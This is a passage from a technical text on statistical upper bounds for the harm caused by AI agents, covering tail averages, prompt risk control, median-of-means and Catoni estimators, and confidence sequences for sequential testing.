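where Q(u) is the u quantile. In the running example, the worst 1% of runs consists of 0.05% with a loss of 1,000 and 0.95% with a loss of 1. Their average is (0.5 + 0.0095)/0.01, or about 51, while the 99% quantile is only 1.

A useful upper bound on the tail average requires an assumption about the tail. The average of the worst runs is never lower than the average of all runs, so any upper bound on the tail average is also an upper bound on the mean loss. The theorem of Bahadur and Savage rules out a useful bound on the mean without such an assumption.

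If losses are capped at 1,000, the evaluator can combine the cap with the exceedance bound to limit the tail average. The clean sample gives an upper bound of 0.299% on the share of runs with a loss above 1. In the worst case, all of these runs reach the cap and the rest of the worst 1% have a loss of 1, so the tail average is at most (2.99 + 0.007)/0.01, or about 300. The same calculation gives 474 for the one-disaster sample. Both bounds are far above the true value of 51 because the test provides little information about the runs that determine it.

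### Applications to language models

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) uses quantile bounds to choose a chatbot's system prompt (its standing instructions). For each candidate prompt, the method computes an upper bound on the entire quantile function of the loss, then uses it to derive a bound on a quantile, a tail average or another measure. It keeps the prompts whose derived bound is below a chosen limit. The stated confidence applies to all the kept prompts at once.

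One experiment tested 20 prompts on 3,500 user queries with the model Flan-T5-XXL, and the Detoxify classifier scored the toxicity of the replies. A prompt passed if, with 95% confidence, the 92.5% quantile of toxicity was at most 0.05. On separate test data, the prompt with the highest average helpfulness score exceeded this limit, while the most helpful of the prompts that passed stayed within it. The first prompt's reply at the 92.5% quantile suggested a way to sabotage a roller coaster. With the second prompt, the model refused the same request.

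This guarantee does not limit how toxic the remaining 7.5% of replies can be. Zollo and colleagues suggest bounding more extreme quantiles in future work, and 3,500 queries are enough for that. Even with δ divided among 20 prompts, the largest score observed for each prompt is a valid upper bound on its 99.8% quantile, though it may be too high to be useful.

A bound may not hold when the queries change. A bound on median toxicity from ordinary queries was 0.00078, but the observed median on hostile queries was 0.00083. Reweighting the ordinary queries to resemble the hostile ones, and allowing for error in the weights, raised the bound to 0.0154, which held but was about 19 times the observed median.

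*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) controls the tail average by filtering replies. An automatic classifier scores each candidate reply, and the system may use only replies that score below a cutoff. To choose the cutoff, the method compares the automatic scores with human ratings on a set of test prompts. For each possible cutoff, it takes the worst human rating among the replies that would pass for each prompt, and bounds the tail average of these worst ratings. If the classifier agrees poorly with the raters, the cutoff is stricter and the system has to generate more replies before one passes.

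Chen and colleagues' experiment used 10,000 prompts and 40 replies to each from Llama 2 7B. They chose the cutoff on 60% of the prompts and tested it on the rest, with target tail averages from 0.15 to 0.35 for the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of cases. They used Detoxify scores in place of human ratings, and versions of Detoxify retrained on biased data as the automatic classifier. All three ways of computing the bound kept the tail average below the target. Their preferred method was the least conservative and required the fewest replies.

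The preferred version relies on the normal approximation, while the other two have guaranteed coverage for any number of prompts if the scores have a known maximum. The approximation had favorable conditions because toxicity scores cannot exceed 1 and, with about 6,000 prompts, even the worst 10% contains some 600 cases. It would fail in the clean sample, where the worst 1% of the observed losses are all 1 and the estimated standard error is zero. The upper bound on the tail average would therefore be 1, while the true value is 51. The running example also violates the theorem's assumption of a continuous distribution.

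### How much severity matters beyond the threshold

Chen and colleagues object that quantiles often understate tail risk because they don't reflect the size of more extreme losses. In the running example, the 99.9% quantile is 1 and would stay 1 if the rare loss were 1 million instead of 1,000. The mean loss, however, would rise to about 500. An evaluator who compares agents by this quantile alone could prefer the one that does far more damage.

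The objection is weaker when the threshold marks a harm that nobody would accept at any size, such as the deletion of a production database. The decision then depends on how often such events happen, which the exceedance bound limits directly. The bound may still be discouraging, since a limit of 0.3% allows up to 3,000 such events in a million runs.

When severity does matter, the evaluator can keep the measured frequency separate from the assumed severity. If s is the average of the losses above 1, the two-band bound for the clean sample becomes

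0.03 + 0.00368 × s

An s of 1,000 gives 3.7, and an s of 10,000 gives 37. A reader who disagrees with the assumed severity can substitute another value without repeating the test.

A limit v on the second moment can replace s. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, losses that occur with probability p add at most √(vp) to the mean. With v = 500.02, the bound is 0.03 + √(500.02 × 0.00368) = 1.39 for the clean sample and 1.70 for the one-disaster sample. Pinelis's formula, which uses v and the sample average, gives 1.28 and 2.54. Counting gives a tighter bound after a disaster because it treats the observed loss of 1,000 as one event, regardless of its size.

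## The median of means

An evaluator who has no cap on losses but knows their standard deviation σ can use the median of means. The evaluator splits the n runs into k blocks of equal size m, averages the losses in each block and takes the median of the k averages. A single enormous loss can distort the average of its own block but hardly moves the median. Versions of this idea appeared in older work on optimization, random sampling and data summaries, according to *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators* (Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues, 2015).

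### The guarantee and its constant

The average of m independent runs has a standard deviation of σ/√m. By Chebyshev's inequality, it differs from the true mean μ by more than 2σ/√m with probability at most 1/4. We call a block bad if its average differs from μ by more than 2σ/√m.

The median can miss the true mean by more than 2σ/√m only if at least half of the blocks are bad. The blocks share no runs, so they are independent, and the number of bad blocks is at worst binomial with probability 1/4. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

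probability of at least k/2 bad blocks ≤ e^(−2k(1/2 − 1/4)²) = e^(−k/8)

With k = ⌈8 ln(1/δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, this is at most δ. Since m = n/k, the margin 2σ/√m equals σ√(4k/n). Apart from rounding, the result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|estimate − μ| ≤ σ√(32 ln(1/δ)/n)

The 32 is the product of 4, from Chebyshev's inequality, and 8, from Hoeffding's. Lugosi and Mendelson give this proof and show that no estimator can guarantee an error below σ√(ln(1/δ)/n) for every distribution with standard deviation σ. The error bound for the median of means is therefore at most √32, or about 5.7, times the best possible bound.

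*Loss Minimization and Parameter Estimation with Heavy Tails* (Hsu and Sabato, 2013) uses a wider margin for each block. A block is then bad with probability at most 1/6, so the method needs fewer blocks. With many runs, this lowers the constant from 32 to 27, the smallest this two-step argument can give.

### What the median discards

For δ = 0.05 the formula calls for 24 blocks. With 1,000 runs it is convenient to use 25 blocks of 40.

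In the clean sample, a block's average is its number of harmful runs divided by 40. The median is either 0 or 0.025, because a median of 0.05 would require 13 blocks with at least two harmful runs each, and the sample has only 20 harmful runs. Assigning runs to blocks at random gives a median of 0.025 with probability 86% and 0 otherwise. In the one-disaster sample, the block with the loss of 1,000 has an average of at least 25, but it is only one of 25 blocks, so the median is still 0.025 with probability 91% and 0 otherwise.

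The margin is 2 × 22.36/√40 = 7.07, so the upper bound is about 7.1 for both samples. An upper bound only has to allow for estimates that are too low, so Cantelli's one-sided inequality can replace Chebyshev's, which reduces the margin to √3 × 22.36/√40 = 6.12. Hoeffding's inequality is also loose, since it bounds the probability of 13 or more bad blocks at 4.4% when the exact binomial probability is 0.34%. Using exact binomial probabilities with Cantelli's inequality can lower the margin to 4.9, which is still nearly three times the 1.73 that Maurer's inequality adds to the plain average when the second moment is known.

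Without its margin, the estimate of the mean loss is dangerously low. It stays near 0.02 in practically every evaluation of 1,000 runs, about one-twentieth of the true value of 0.5195, and does not change noticeably when a disaster occurs. Losses of 1,000 would have to occur in at least 13 of the 25 blocks to move the median, and each block has only a 2% chance of containing one. With 25 blocks, the test would need about 35,000 runs before a typical block contained a loss of 1,000.

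The plain average is often further from the truth, with a root-mean-square error of 0.71 compared with about 0.5 for the median of means. But the plain average is correct on average over repeated evaluations, and it rises when a disaster occurs. The median of means is too low almost every time, so a developer who reported it alone would make agent B look like agent A.

The evaluator needs σ to compute the margin but not the estimate. With the sample standard deviation in place of σ, the bound for the clean sample is only 0.07, and coverage drops to 39%, as with the normal approximation.

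### When the method helps

The table compares the margin from the formula above with Chebyshev's margin for the plain average. Both allow for errors in either direction and use the true σ of the running example.

| Failure probability δ | Blocks | Median of means | Plain average, Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| 1% | 37 | 8.6 | 7.1 |
| 0.1% | 56 | 10.5 | 22.4 |
| 0.0001% | 111 | 14.9 | 707 |

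The median of means has the smaller margin only when δ is below about 0.6%. Hsu and Sabato found improvements over the plain average in simulations, but they say the large constants limit these gains to cases that require very high confidence.

For upper bounds on harm, the median of means is better compared with Maurer's inequality, which has a smaller allowance at every δ. The advantage of the median of means is that it limits how far one rare, extreme loss can raise the bound. The agent described earlier causes a loss of 22,361 once in a million runs, so its true mean loss is 0.022 and its second moment is also 500. If that loss occurs in a test of 1,000 runs, Maurer's bound rises to 24.1, while the median-of-means bound stays at about 7.1.

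The method is also useful for quantities that can be negative, such as the difference between two agents' losses on the same task. Maurer's inequality does not apply to them, so the options are Chebyshev's inequality, Cantelli's inequality, or a robust estimator such as this one.

### Why the estimate depends on δ

The number of blocks depends on δ, so changing δ changes the estimate as well as the margin. For a failure probability of 0.1%, the evaluator needs 56 blocks instead of 24. At most 21 of the 56 can contain a harmful run in either sample of the running example, so the estimate falls from 0.025 to exactly 0.

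Devroye and colleagues distinguish estimators designed for one δ from estimators that achieve a sub-Gaussian error for a range of δ. They prove that no estimator of the second kind exists if the evaluator knows only that the variance is finite.

Lugosi and Mendelson give a simplified proof with two agents whose losses are Poisson counts. The expected total loss over n runs is 1 for the mild agent and a large number c for the severe agent. A total of exactly c is common for the severe agent and extremely rare for the mild one. Once the total is known, the distribution of losses across the runs is the same for both agents, so the individual losses give no further information about which agent produced them.

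At a moderate δ, the guarantee for the severe agent requires the estimate to be near c/n in at least half of the samples with total c. The mild agent, whose true mean is 1/n and whose σ is much smaller, occasionally produces the same samples, and the estimate is then far too high. If δ is smaller than the probability of this error, the error violates the guarantee for the mild agent, so one estimator cannot satisfy both requirements.

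The values of δ in this simplified proof are impractically small. With a constant of 50 in the error bound, the smaller δ is about e^(−1,562,500). An evaluator whose test plan specifies one δ in advance loses nothing by designing the estimator for that value.

If σ is known to lie between two limits whose ratio is R, Devroye and colleagues can construct a single estimator that works for every δ down to about e^(−n/2). They compute confidence intervals for δ = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Starting from the widest, they add narrower intervals as long as all of them still share a point, then take the midpoint of the overlap as the estimate. The constant in the error bound is about 24R, compared with 5.7 for an estimator designed for a single δ.

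If the losses have a finite third moment, the evaluator can choose the number of blocks without reference to δ. The theorem that shows this, which Lugosi and Mendelson credit to Minsker and Strawn, requires blocks large enough for their averages to be roughly normal. For the running example at δ = 0.05, its conditions require at least about 3.8 million runs.

### When the variance is infinite

The median of means still works if the variance is infinite, as long as the evaluator knows a limit on a lower moment. Let w be the average of |X − μ|^p, where X is the loss of one run and p = 1 + α for some α between 0 and 1. *Bilateral Trade Under Heavy-Tailed Valuations* (2026) gives a short proof in which the von Bahr-Esseen inequality replaces the usual formula for the variance of a sum. For a block of m runs, it implies that

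average of |block average − μ|^p ≤ 2w/m^(p−1)

By Markov's inequality, the block's average then misses μ by more than

(8w)^(1/p) / m^((p−1)/p)

with probability at most 1/4. The count of bad blocks is the same as before, so this is the margin for the median, again with failure probability e^(−k/8). The evaluator needs p and w for the margin but not for the estimate.

With p = 1.5, the margin shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), the best achievable rate, but the published constants differ. For the running example with 1,000 runs and p = 1.5, the formula above gives a margin of 7.5, while the older formula in *Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) gives 12.3.

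The plain average of non-negative losses also has a valid upper bound in this case. Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, prove a general inequality that includes a recent result by Aminian for averages. If u is the average of X^p, the bound is

U = x̄ + u^(1/p) × (p ln(1/δ)/((p − 1)n))^((p−1)/p)

For p = 2, this is Maurer's bound. The next table shows how much each method adds to its estimate in the running example, depending on which moment the evaluator knows. The median of means uses 25 blocks, and δ is 0.05 for the plain average.

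| Known moment | Median of means, 1,000 runs | Median of means, 100,000 runs | Plain average, 1,000 runs | Plain average, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 2 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.73 | 0.17 |
| p = 1.5 | 7.5 | 1.6 | 1.31 | 0.28 |
| p = 1.1 | 6.8 | 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.49 |

For p = 2, the margin for the median of means is 10.0 instead of 7.07 because the von Bahr-Esseen inequality includes a factor of 2 that is unnecessary when the variance is finite. With 1,000 runs, lower moments give smaller margins because one rare loss of 1,000 inflates them less. With 100,000 runs, the order is reversed. These margins assume the evaluator knows the moment exactly, which will rarely be the case.

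The median of means keeps the best possible rate even if some of the data are corrupt, as *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025) shows for infinite variance. The evaluator must use more than twice as many blocks as there are corrupt records, so that fewer than half the blocks contain one. This protects an evaluation against a faulty damage score, but it also means that a real disaster barely changes the estimate.

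### Versions with better constants

The constant √32 comes from a proof that must hold for the worst distribution. *U-statistics of growing order and sub-Gaussian mean estimators with sharp constants* (Minsker, 2022) shows that the constant can fall to about √π, or 1.77, when there are many blocks and each is large enough for its average to be nearly normal. The best possible constant is √2, or 1.41, which Catoni's estimator reaches when σ is known.

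Overlapping blocks close most of this gap. Minsker averages every subset of m runs and takes the median of those averages. This version reaches √2 in large samples if the losses have a sufficiently smooth density and slightly more than 2.6 finite moments. Computing it exactly is infeasible for 1,000 runs and subsets of 40.

*Efficient median of means estimator* (Minsker, 2023) presents a version that needs less computation and weaker assumptions. The evaluator divides the runs into small groups and averages the runs in every combination of a few groups. For example, 1,000 runs make 100 groups of 10, and choosing four groups at a time gives about 3.9 million averages of 40 runs each. The constant still approaches √2, and the losses need only slightly more than two finite moments.

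These constants do not apply to the running example, which has only 1,000 runs. If they did, they would reduce the two-sided margin from 7.1 to about 2.4 with √π and 1.9 with √2. Minsker's results contain error terms that depend on how close a block's average is to a normal distribution. For blocks of 40 runs, the formula for that distance gives about 6, but the distance is a difference between two probabilities and cannot exceed 1. The formula gives a value below 1 only when each block has at least about 72,000 runs. Overlapping blocks also don't make the estimate more sensitive to disasters, because a loss of 1,000 appears in only 4% of the subsets.

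### Many metrics at once

An evaluator may want bounds on several kinds of harm from the same runs, such as money lost, records deleted and hours of outage. As with severity bands, the evaluator can divide δ by the number of metrics d. The margin for the median of means then grows with √ln(d/δ). At δ = 0.05, it is 41% wider for 20 metrics than for one, and 82% wider for 1,000. Chebyshev's margin for the plain average is about 4.5 times as wide for 20 metrics as for one, so with 20 metrics the median of means has the smaller margin even at δ = 0.05.

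*Phase Transitions in Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation under $\ell_p$ Norms* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2026) proves that this growth is the best possible, up to a constant factor, when the metrics are uncorrelated and have equal variances. Its estimator uses 2⌈ln(d/δ)⌉ blocks and takes the median separately for each metric.

Dividing δ does not work for an infinite family of metrics, such as the losses of every possible setting of a model. *Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means* (Høgsgaard and Paudice, 2025) covers families that a finite set of metrics can approximate closely enough, with the size of that set replacing d. Its theorem also allows infinite variance, but the constants are far too large for practical use. The theorem requires at least 7,002 blocks and, when the variance is finite, at least 102,400σ²/ε² runs per block for an accuracy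 of ε. With the σ of the running example and an accuracy of 1, the total is about 360 billion runs.

### Random blocks and reproducibility

The guarantee holds for any assignment of runs to blocks that does not depend on the losses. Hsu and Sabato assign runs at random, while Aden-Ali and colleagues use a fixed rule based on each run's number. With random assignment, two evaluators can get different estimates from the same data. For the clean sample, about a quarter of the time, one would get 0 and the other 0.025.

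That difference is negligible beside a margin of 7, but it can matter when losses vary more or the result is close to an approval limit. *Reproducible Aggregation of Sample-Split Statistics* (2023) warns that researchers could repeat a random procedure until they get a result they like. An evaluator can rule this out by publishing the assignment rule, or the random number generator's seed, before the test. If some tasks share a template, the rule should keep them in one block. The blocks then remain independent, although the average of such a block may vary by more than σ/√m.

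Combining many random assignments also makes the result more stable. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) proves for a related class of estimators that averaging over more splits always reduces the variation due to the splitting. For the median of means, a simple way to combine the estimates from all the assignments is to take their median. This median misses by more than the margin only if at least half of the estimates do, which by Markov's inequality has probability at most 2δ. Minsker's version with all possible subsets involves no random choice, and it keeps the finite-sample guarantee of the ordinary median of means without doubling δ. In the running example, its estimate is 0.025 for both samples.

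## Catoni's estimator and its sequential version

Catoni's estimator leaves ordinary losses almost unchanged and shrinks extreme ones, so a disaster moves it less than the plain average, which counts the disaster in full, but more than the median of means, which hardly changes. *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance* (Catoni, 2010) proves an error bound for the case where the evaluator knows the standard deviation σ. The bound's leading constant is √2, compared with √32 for the simple version of the median of means.

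### How the estimator shrinks large losses

The plain average is the value y at which the deviations X_i − y add up to zero. Catoni's estimator first passes each deviation through an influence function ψ, then solves

Σ ψ(α(X_i − y)) = 0

for y. The positive number α sets the scale at which the shrinking begins. The influence function is

ψ(x) = sign(x) × ln(1 + |x| + x²/2)

where sign(x) is 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x. Near zero, ψ(x) is almost equal to x. For large x it grows only logarithmically, so ψ(10) is 4.1 and ψ(100) is 8.5. The sum falls as y rises, which makes the solution easy to find. In Catoni's experiments, two rounds of a simple correction to the plain average were enough.

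For an upper bound with failure probability δ, the margin η and the scale α are

η = σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 2 ln(1/δ)))

α = √(2 ln(1/δ)/(n(σ² + η²)))

The upper bound is the estimate plus η. With many runs, η is close to σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/n), which gives the constant √2. A two-sided interval uses δ/2 in place of δ.

The estimator noticeably shrinks deviations once they reach about 1/α. This threshold grows with √n, so the estimate approaches the true mean as the test gets longer. Catoni contrasts this with classical robust statistics, which often estimates another center of the distribution, such as the median.

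### Why the variance is enough

The proof resembles Maurer's proof for the plain average, but it also works for quantities that can be negative. It uses the inequality

e^(−ψ(x)) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2

For negative x the two sides are equal. For positive x the left side is 1/(1 + x + x²/2), and the inequality holds because (1 + x + x²/2)(1 − x + x²/2) = 1 + x⁴/4, which is at least 1.

Now put α(X − y) in place of x, with y = μ − η, and average over all possible losses. The right-hand side becomes

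1 − αη + (α²/2)(σ² + η²)

This depends only on the variance, however heavy the tail. As in Maurer's proof, it follows that the average of e^(−Σψ) over n runs is at most

e^(−nαη + nα²(σ² + η²)/2)

With the values of α and η above, nαη equals 2 ln(1/δ) and the other term equals ln(1/δ), so the expression equals δ. By Markov's inequality, the sum Σψ is zero or negative at y = μ − η with probability at most δ. Otherwise the sum is positive there, so the estimate is above μ − η, which means the true mean is below the estimate plus η.

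A symmetric argument limits overestimates, which Maurer's proof cannot do for the plain average. *A Variance only Deviation Bound* describes the strategy as accepting a biased estimator that outliers barely affect, then bounding the bias and the random error together.

The runs must be independent, but they can have different distributions. Catoni shows that the same bound holds for the average of the runs' means, with σ² replaced by the average squared distance from that average. This suits evaluations where every task is different.

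### Results in the running example

With 1,000 runs, σ = 22.4 and δ = 0.05, the one-sided margin is 1.74 and 1/α is about 290. In the one-disaster sample, the loss of 1,000 counts as about 680, so the estimate is 0.70 and the upper bound is 2.43. The two-sided 95% interval has a margin of 1.93 and uses a slightly larger α. The same loss then counts as about 650, so the estimate is 0.67 and the upper limit is 2.60.

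The table compares one-sided 95% bounds that require a known variance or second moment. The median-of-means bound is the sharpest version, which uses Cantelli's inequality and exact binomial probabilities.

| Method | Clean sample | One-disaster sample |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, Maurer | 1.75 | 2.75 |
| Plain average, Pinelis | 1.28 | 2.54 |
| Median of means | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Catoni | 1.76 | 2.43 |

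Catoni's estimator gives no improvement in the clean sample, which has no large loss to shrink. After a disaster, its bound is only 12% lower than Maurer's. The loss of 1,000 is just 3.4 times the threshold of 290, so the estimator still counts about two-thirds of it. The margin, which makes up most of the bound, is also almost the same for both methods.

Catoni's bound has a larger advantage over Maurer's when the loss is more extreme. If the agent that causes a loss of 22,361 once in a million runs does so once in a test of 1,000 runs, Catoni's estimator counts that loss as about 2,300. Catoni's bound is then 4.1, while Maurer's is 24.1.

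The advantage also looks much greater for two-sided intervals, where the plain average has to rely on Chebyshev's inequality:

| Failure probability δ | Catoni | Median of means | Plain average, Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.93 | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| 1% | 2.31 | 8.6 | 7.1 |
| 0.1% | 2.78 | 10.5 | 22.4 |
| 0.0001% | 3.86 | 14.9 | 707 |

Very small values of δ matter when an evaluator compares many candidates and needs all the estimates to be right at once. Catoni's example is a model that uses 10 out of 100 possible parameters, which allows 17 trillion combinations.

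For non-negative losses, however, Maurer's inequality already limits underestimates about as well, so Catoni's estimator mainly prevents false alarms. Suppose a regulator approves an agent only if its 95% bound is at most 2.5. The agent in the running example has a true mean loss of 0.5195, so it should be approved. With Maurer's bound, the regulator rejects it if even one disaster occurs during the evaluation, which happens 39% of the time. With Catoni's bound, the regulator rejects it only if at least two occur, which happens 9% of the time.

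The estimate alone is too low on average, at about 0.36, and its root-mean-square error of 0.51 is close to that of the median of means.

### Flatter influence functions

Catoni's guarantee holds for any non-decreasing ψ that lies between −ln(1 − x + x²/2) and ln(1 + x + x²/2). Of these, the function above stays closest to the plain average. The flattest choice stops growing at ln 2, so no loss in the running example can count as more than about 200. With it, the margin is unchanged and the bound for the one-disaster sample falls from 2.43 to 1.96.

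This lower bound depends heavily on σ being right. With three losses of 1,000 in the test, the plain average would be about 3.02, but the bound with the flattest function would be only 2.36. If σ is 22.4, losses of 1,000 can occur at most about once in 2,000 runs, so three in one test would be unlikely. An evaluator who saw three would have good reason to doubt the value of σ, but could not detect the problem from the bound alone.

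### When σ is unknown

An evaluator who knows only an upper limit on σ can use that limit instead. The bound stays valid, and the margin grows in proportion to the limit. A guess that is too low may invalidate the bound. In the running example, the guess can be somewhat too low and the bound for the clean sample will still be above the true mean, as long as the assumed σ is above about 6.5.

With an assumed σ of 1, the bound for the clean sample is 0.10. One disaster raises the bound only to 0.20, still below the true mean, because the loss of 1,000 now counts as only about 104. Coverage is below 0.2%. Maurer's bound with the same wrong σ would have 39% coverage, because a single disaster lifts the plain average above the true mean.

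Using the sample standard deviation gives 0.031 for the clean sample and a coverage of 39%, as with the other methods that estimate the spread this way. Catoni tried the same substitution in simulations and found that it did no harm, though he says there is "no mathematical warrant" for it. In one test, with samples of 100, a tenth of the values came from a component with a standard deviation of 30 and the rest were much less spread out. In another, with samples of 1,000, the wide component supplied 1% of the values. Each sample therefore contained about ten values from the wide component, enough to show that the variance is large, whereas a typical sample in the running example contains no loss of 1,000.

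If the evaluator knows an upper bound on the kurtosis, they can estimate σ from the same runs they use to estimate the mean. They split the runs into small blocks, compute the variance within each block, and combine these variances through an influence function so that one extreme block cannot dominate. They then use the result to set α for the mean estimate. The evaluator must add the failure probabilities of the two estimates. As the number of runs grows, the margin approaches the one for a known σ.

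The first step needs many runs when the kurtosis is high. Catoni's simplest sufficient condition is

ln(1/ε) ≤ n/(36(κ − 1)) − 1/8

where κ is the kurtosis limit and the variance estimate may fail with probability 2ε. For the running example, with a kurtosis of about 2,000 and a total failure probability of 5%, this takes about 274,000 runs. With 1,000 runs, the condition allows a kurtosis of at most 8.3.

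Without a limit on kurtosis, Catoni's procedure still gives an estimate, but not a bound. It builds on a method by Lepski, computing an interval for each of many possible variances and picking the middle of the smallest interval that overlaps all the larger ones. The error is at most about twice what it would be if the variance were known. But this limit is a multiple of the unknown σ, so the evaluator can't calculate it.

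### Sharper constants

No estimator can improve on Catoni's leading constant for every distribution, because even normally distributed data require an error of this size. *Beyond Catoni* (Gupta, Hopkins and Price, 2024) shows that a smaller constant is possible in two situations.

The first is estimating several means at once, such as money lost and hours of outage, with error measured as the straight-line distance from the estimate to the true point. The standard approach applies Catoni's estimator in every direction, keeps the points consistent with all the resulting intervals and takes the center of the smallest ball that contains them. With d quantities, this multiplies the error by √(2d/(d + 1)), which is 1.15 for two quantities and approaches 1.41 for many. Gupta and colleagues prove that a smaller factor is possible whenever d is at least 2, but they do not calculate how much smaller.

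Their theorem requires a known upper bound on the variance in every direction and n ≥ C ln(1/δ) ≥ C²d for an unspecified constant C. At δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so even for two quantities the condition can hold only if C is at most 1.5. An evaluator who only wants a separate upper bound for each quantity can divide δ among them instead.

The second situation involves a single mean when a fixed share of the variance comes from values far from it. Gupta and colleagues call such distributions "inlier-light". They measure distance in units of

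T = σ√(n/(2 ln(2/δ)))

which is 260 in the running example. The losses of 1,000 lie almost four of these units from the mean and supply nearly all the variance, so the agent qualifies. The smaller constant is possible because, far from zero, the two limits on ψ leave some room between them. A suitable function can use this room to reduce the effect of distant values on the exponential average.

The reduction is always less than 25%, and the theorem adds a term proportional to ln(1/δ)/n with another unspecified constant, so it gives no usable number for 1,000 runs. The method still requires a known limit on σ and a rough first estimate, which can come from the median of means on a small separate share of the runs. According to Gupta and colleagues, Lee and Valiant removed the need to know the variance for the estimate but not for the margin.

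### Stopping when the results look good

The bounds in this section so far assume that the evaluator fixed the number of runs in advance. Suppose an evaluator instead recalculates the 95% Clopper-Pearson bound after every run and stops as soon as the bound falls below 1%. This can happen after 299 runs if none were harmful, 473 if one was, 628 if two were, 773 if three were, or 913 if four were.

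If the agent's true harm rate is exactly 1%, each of these results has a probability of at most 5% on its own, but the probability that at least one occurs is about 12%. The bound can fail at every check, and the evaluator stops when it does. With heavy-tailed losses, the evaluator is tempted to stop before the first disaster, which selects the samples that most understate the harm.

Hongjian Wang and Aaditya Ramdas measured this effect for Catoni's interval in *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation*. They drew up to 800 observations from a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a finite variance but an infinite fourth moment, and recalculated the interval as the data arrived. Soon, the interval had missed the true mean at least once in more than 5% of the 250 repetitions. If monitoring never ends, the interval is certain to miss the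 mean eventually.

### Bounds that hold at every sample size

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that with probability at least 1 − δ all contain the true mean, so the evaluator can stop sampling at any time and for any reason. Wang and Ramdas construct one by combining Catoni's influence function with the idea behind the betting bounds.

For each candidate mean m, the evaluator chooses a positive number λ_i before seeing run i and keeps track of the product

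W_t = Π exp(−ψ(λ_i(X_i − m)) − λ_i²σ²/2), over i = 1, …, t

If m is the true mean, the inequality for e^(−ψ) implies that each factor has an average of at most 1, whatever happened in earlier runs. W_t then behaves like a gambler's wealth in a game that is fair or unfavorable, and by Ville's inequality it ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. The upper bound after t runs is the largest m for which

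Σ ψ(λ_i(X_i − m)) ≥ −(σ²/2) Σ λ_i² − ln(1/δ)

The betting bounds need a cap on the loss to keep the wealth from going negative. Here each factor is an exponential and therefore positive, so a limit on the variance can replace the cap. The runs may depend on one another, provided that, given the earlier results, the next loss always has the same expected value and a variance of at most σ².

Wang and Ramdas set λ_t to the value of α that Catoni would use for a test of t runs, so it shrinks roughly as 1/√t. In 2,000 repetitions with up to 800 observations each, their sequence's failure rate stayed within the 5% limit. They also compared it with the alternative of giving Catoni's interval a smaller failure probability at each sample size, so that the total is at most δ. In one example, the lower limit of their sequence rose above zero after 246 observations, while the alternative needed 880.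 The alternative wastes most of its failure probability because intervals at neighboring sample sizes tend to fail together.

A third method in their comparison uses the Dubins-Savage inequality, a sequential counterpart of Chebyshev's. In the running example with 1,000 runs, this method gives a two-sided 95% margin of 19.2, compared with about 2.7 for the Catoni-style method. On normally distributed data, the Catoni-style intervals were about as narrow as those from methods valid only for light tails.

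### The price in width

In the running example, Wang and Ramdas's intervals are substantially wider than Catoni's for a fixed sample, although they describe them as "only ever so slightly wider." At 1,000 runs, the one-sided margin is 2.58 instead of 1.74, so the bound is 2.60 for the clean sample and 3.06 for the one-disaster sample if the disaster occurs in run 500. At 10,000 runs, the margin is 1.08, about twice the fixed-sample 0.55.

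An evaluator with a planned test length can avoid most of this cost by keeping λ constant at Catoni's α for that length. The bound still holds at every stopping time, and the margin after t runs is approximately

λσ²/2 + ln(1/δ)/(λt)

In a test planned for 1,000 runs, the margin after 1,000 runs is 1.73, almost the same as it would be without the option to stop early. Stopping at 500 runs gives a margin of 2.60, compared with 2.46 for a test planned for 500. Continuing to 2,000 runs gives 1.30, compared with 1.23 for a test planned for 2,000. The disadvantage becomes significant in much longer tests, because the margin never falls below 0.86.

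Stitching divides testing into periods that grow exponentially in length, keeping λ constant within each period and lowering it for the next. The interval's width then shrinks in proportion to √(ln ln t/t), the best possible rate in the long run. However, the constants in this width are large, and Wang and Ramdas saw no benefit from stitching with up to 10,000 observations.

Because all the bounds in a sequence hold simultaneously, the evaluator may also keep the lowest upper bound so far, provided the mean loss stays constant. If a developer updates the agent halfway through the test, bounds computed before the update don't apply to the new version.

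As with a fixed number of runs, non-negative losses do not need the influence function to get a valid upper bound. Maurer's inequality leads to a sequence based on a weighted average of the losses themselves:

U = (Σ λ_i X_i + (v/2) Σ λ_i² + ln(1/δ))/Σ λ_i

With the decreasing λ_t above, it gives the same 2.60 for the clean sample and 3.38 instead of 3.06 for the one-disaster sample. The influence function again only reduces the increase after a disaster.

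### Sequences for infinite variance

If the variance may be infinite, the evaluator can use a known upper bound w on the mean of |X − μ|^p, for some p between 1 and 2. Wang and Ramdas replace x²/2 in the influence function with |x|^p/p, and λ_i²σ²/2 in the product with λ_i^p w/p. When they let λ_t shrink as t^(−1/p), the interval's width shrinks at the best rate for a fixed sample size, up to logarithmic factors. They demonstrate the method with p = 1.5 on data from a Pareto distribution with infinite variance.

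The limit w may grow during the test, for example because later tasks put more money at risk. If it grows as t^γ, the intervals still shrink, but more slowly, as long as γ is below p − 1.

*Catoni-style Confidence Sequences under Infinite Variance* (Bhatt, Fang and colleagues, 2022) uses a smaller constant in front of |x|^p. For p = 1.5, this lowers the constant from 0.67 to 0.44, the lowest value for which a suitable influence function exists. In the running example, w is about 16.2 for p = 1.5. With a fixed λ chosen for 1,000 runs, the smaller constant lowers the one-sided margin at 1,000 runs from 1.33 to 1.01. The plain average has a margin of 1.31 when the evaluator knows the average of X^1.5.

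## How heavy the tails of measured AI harms are

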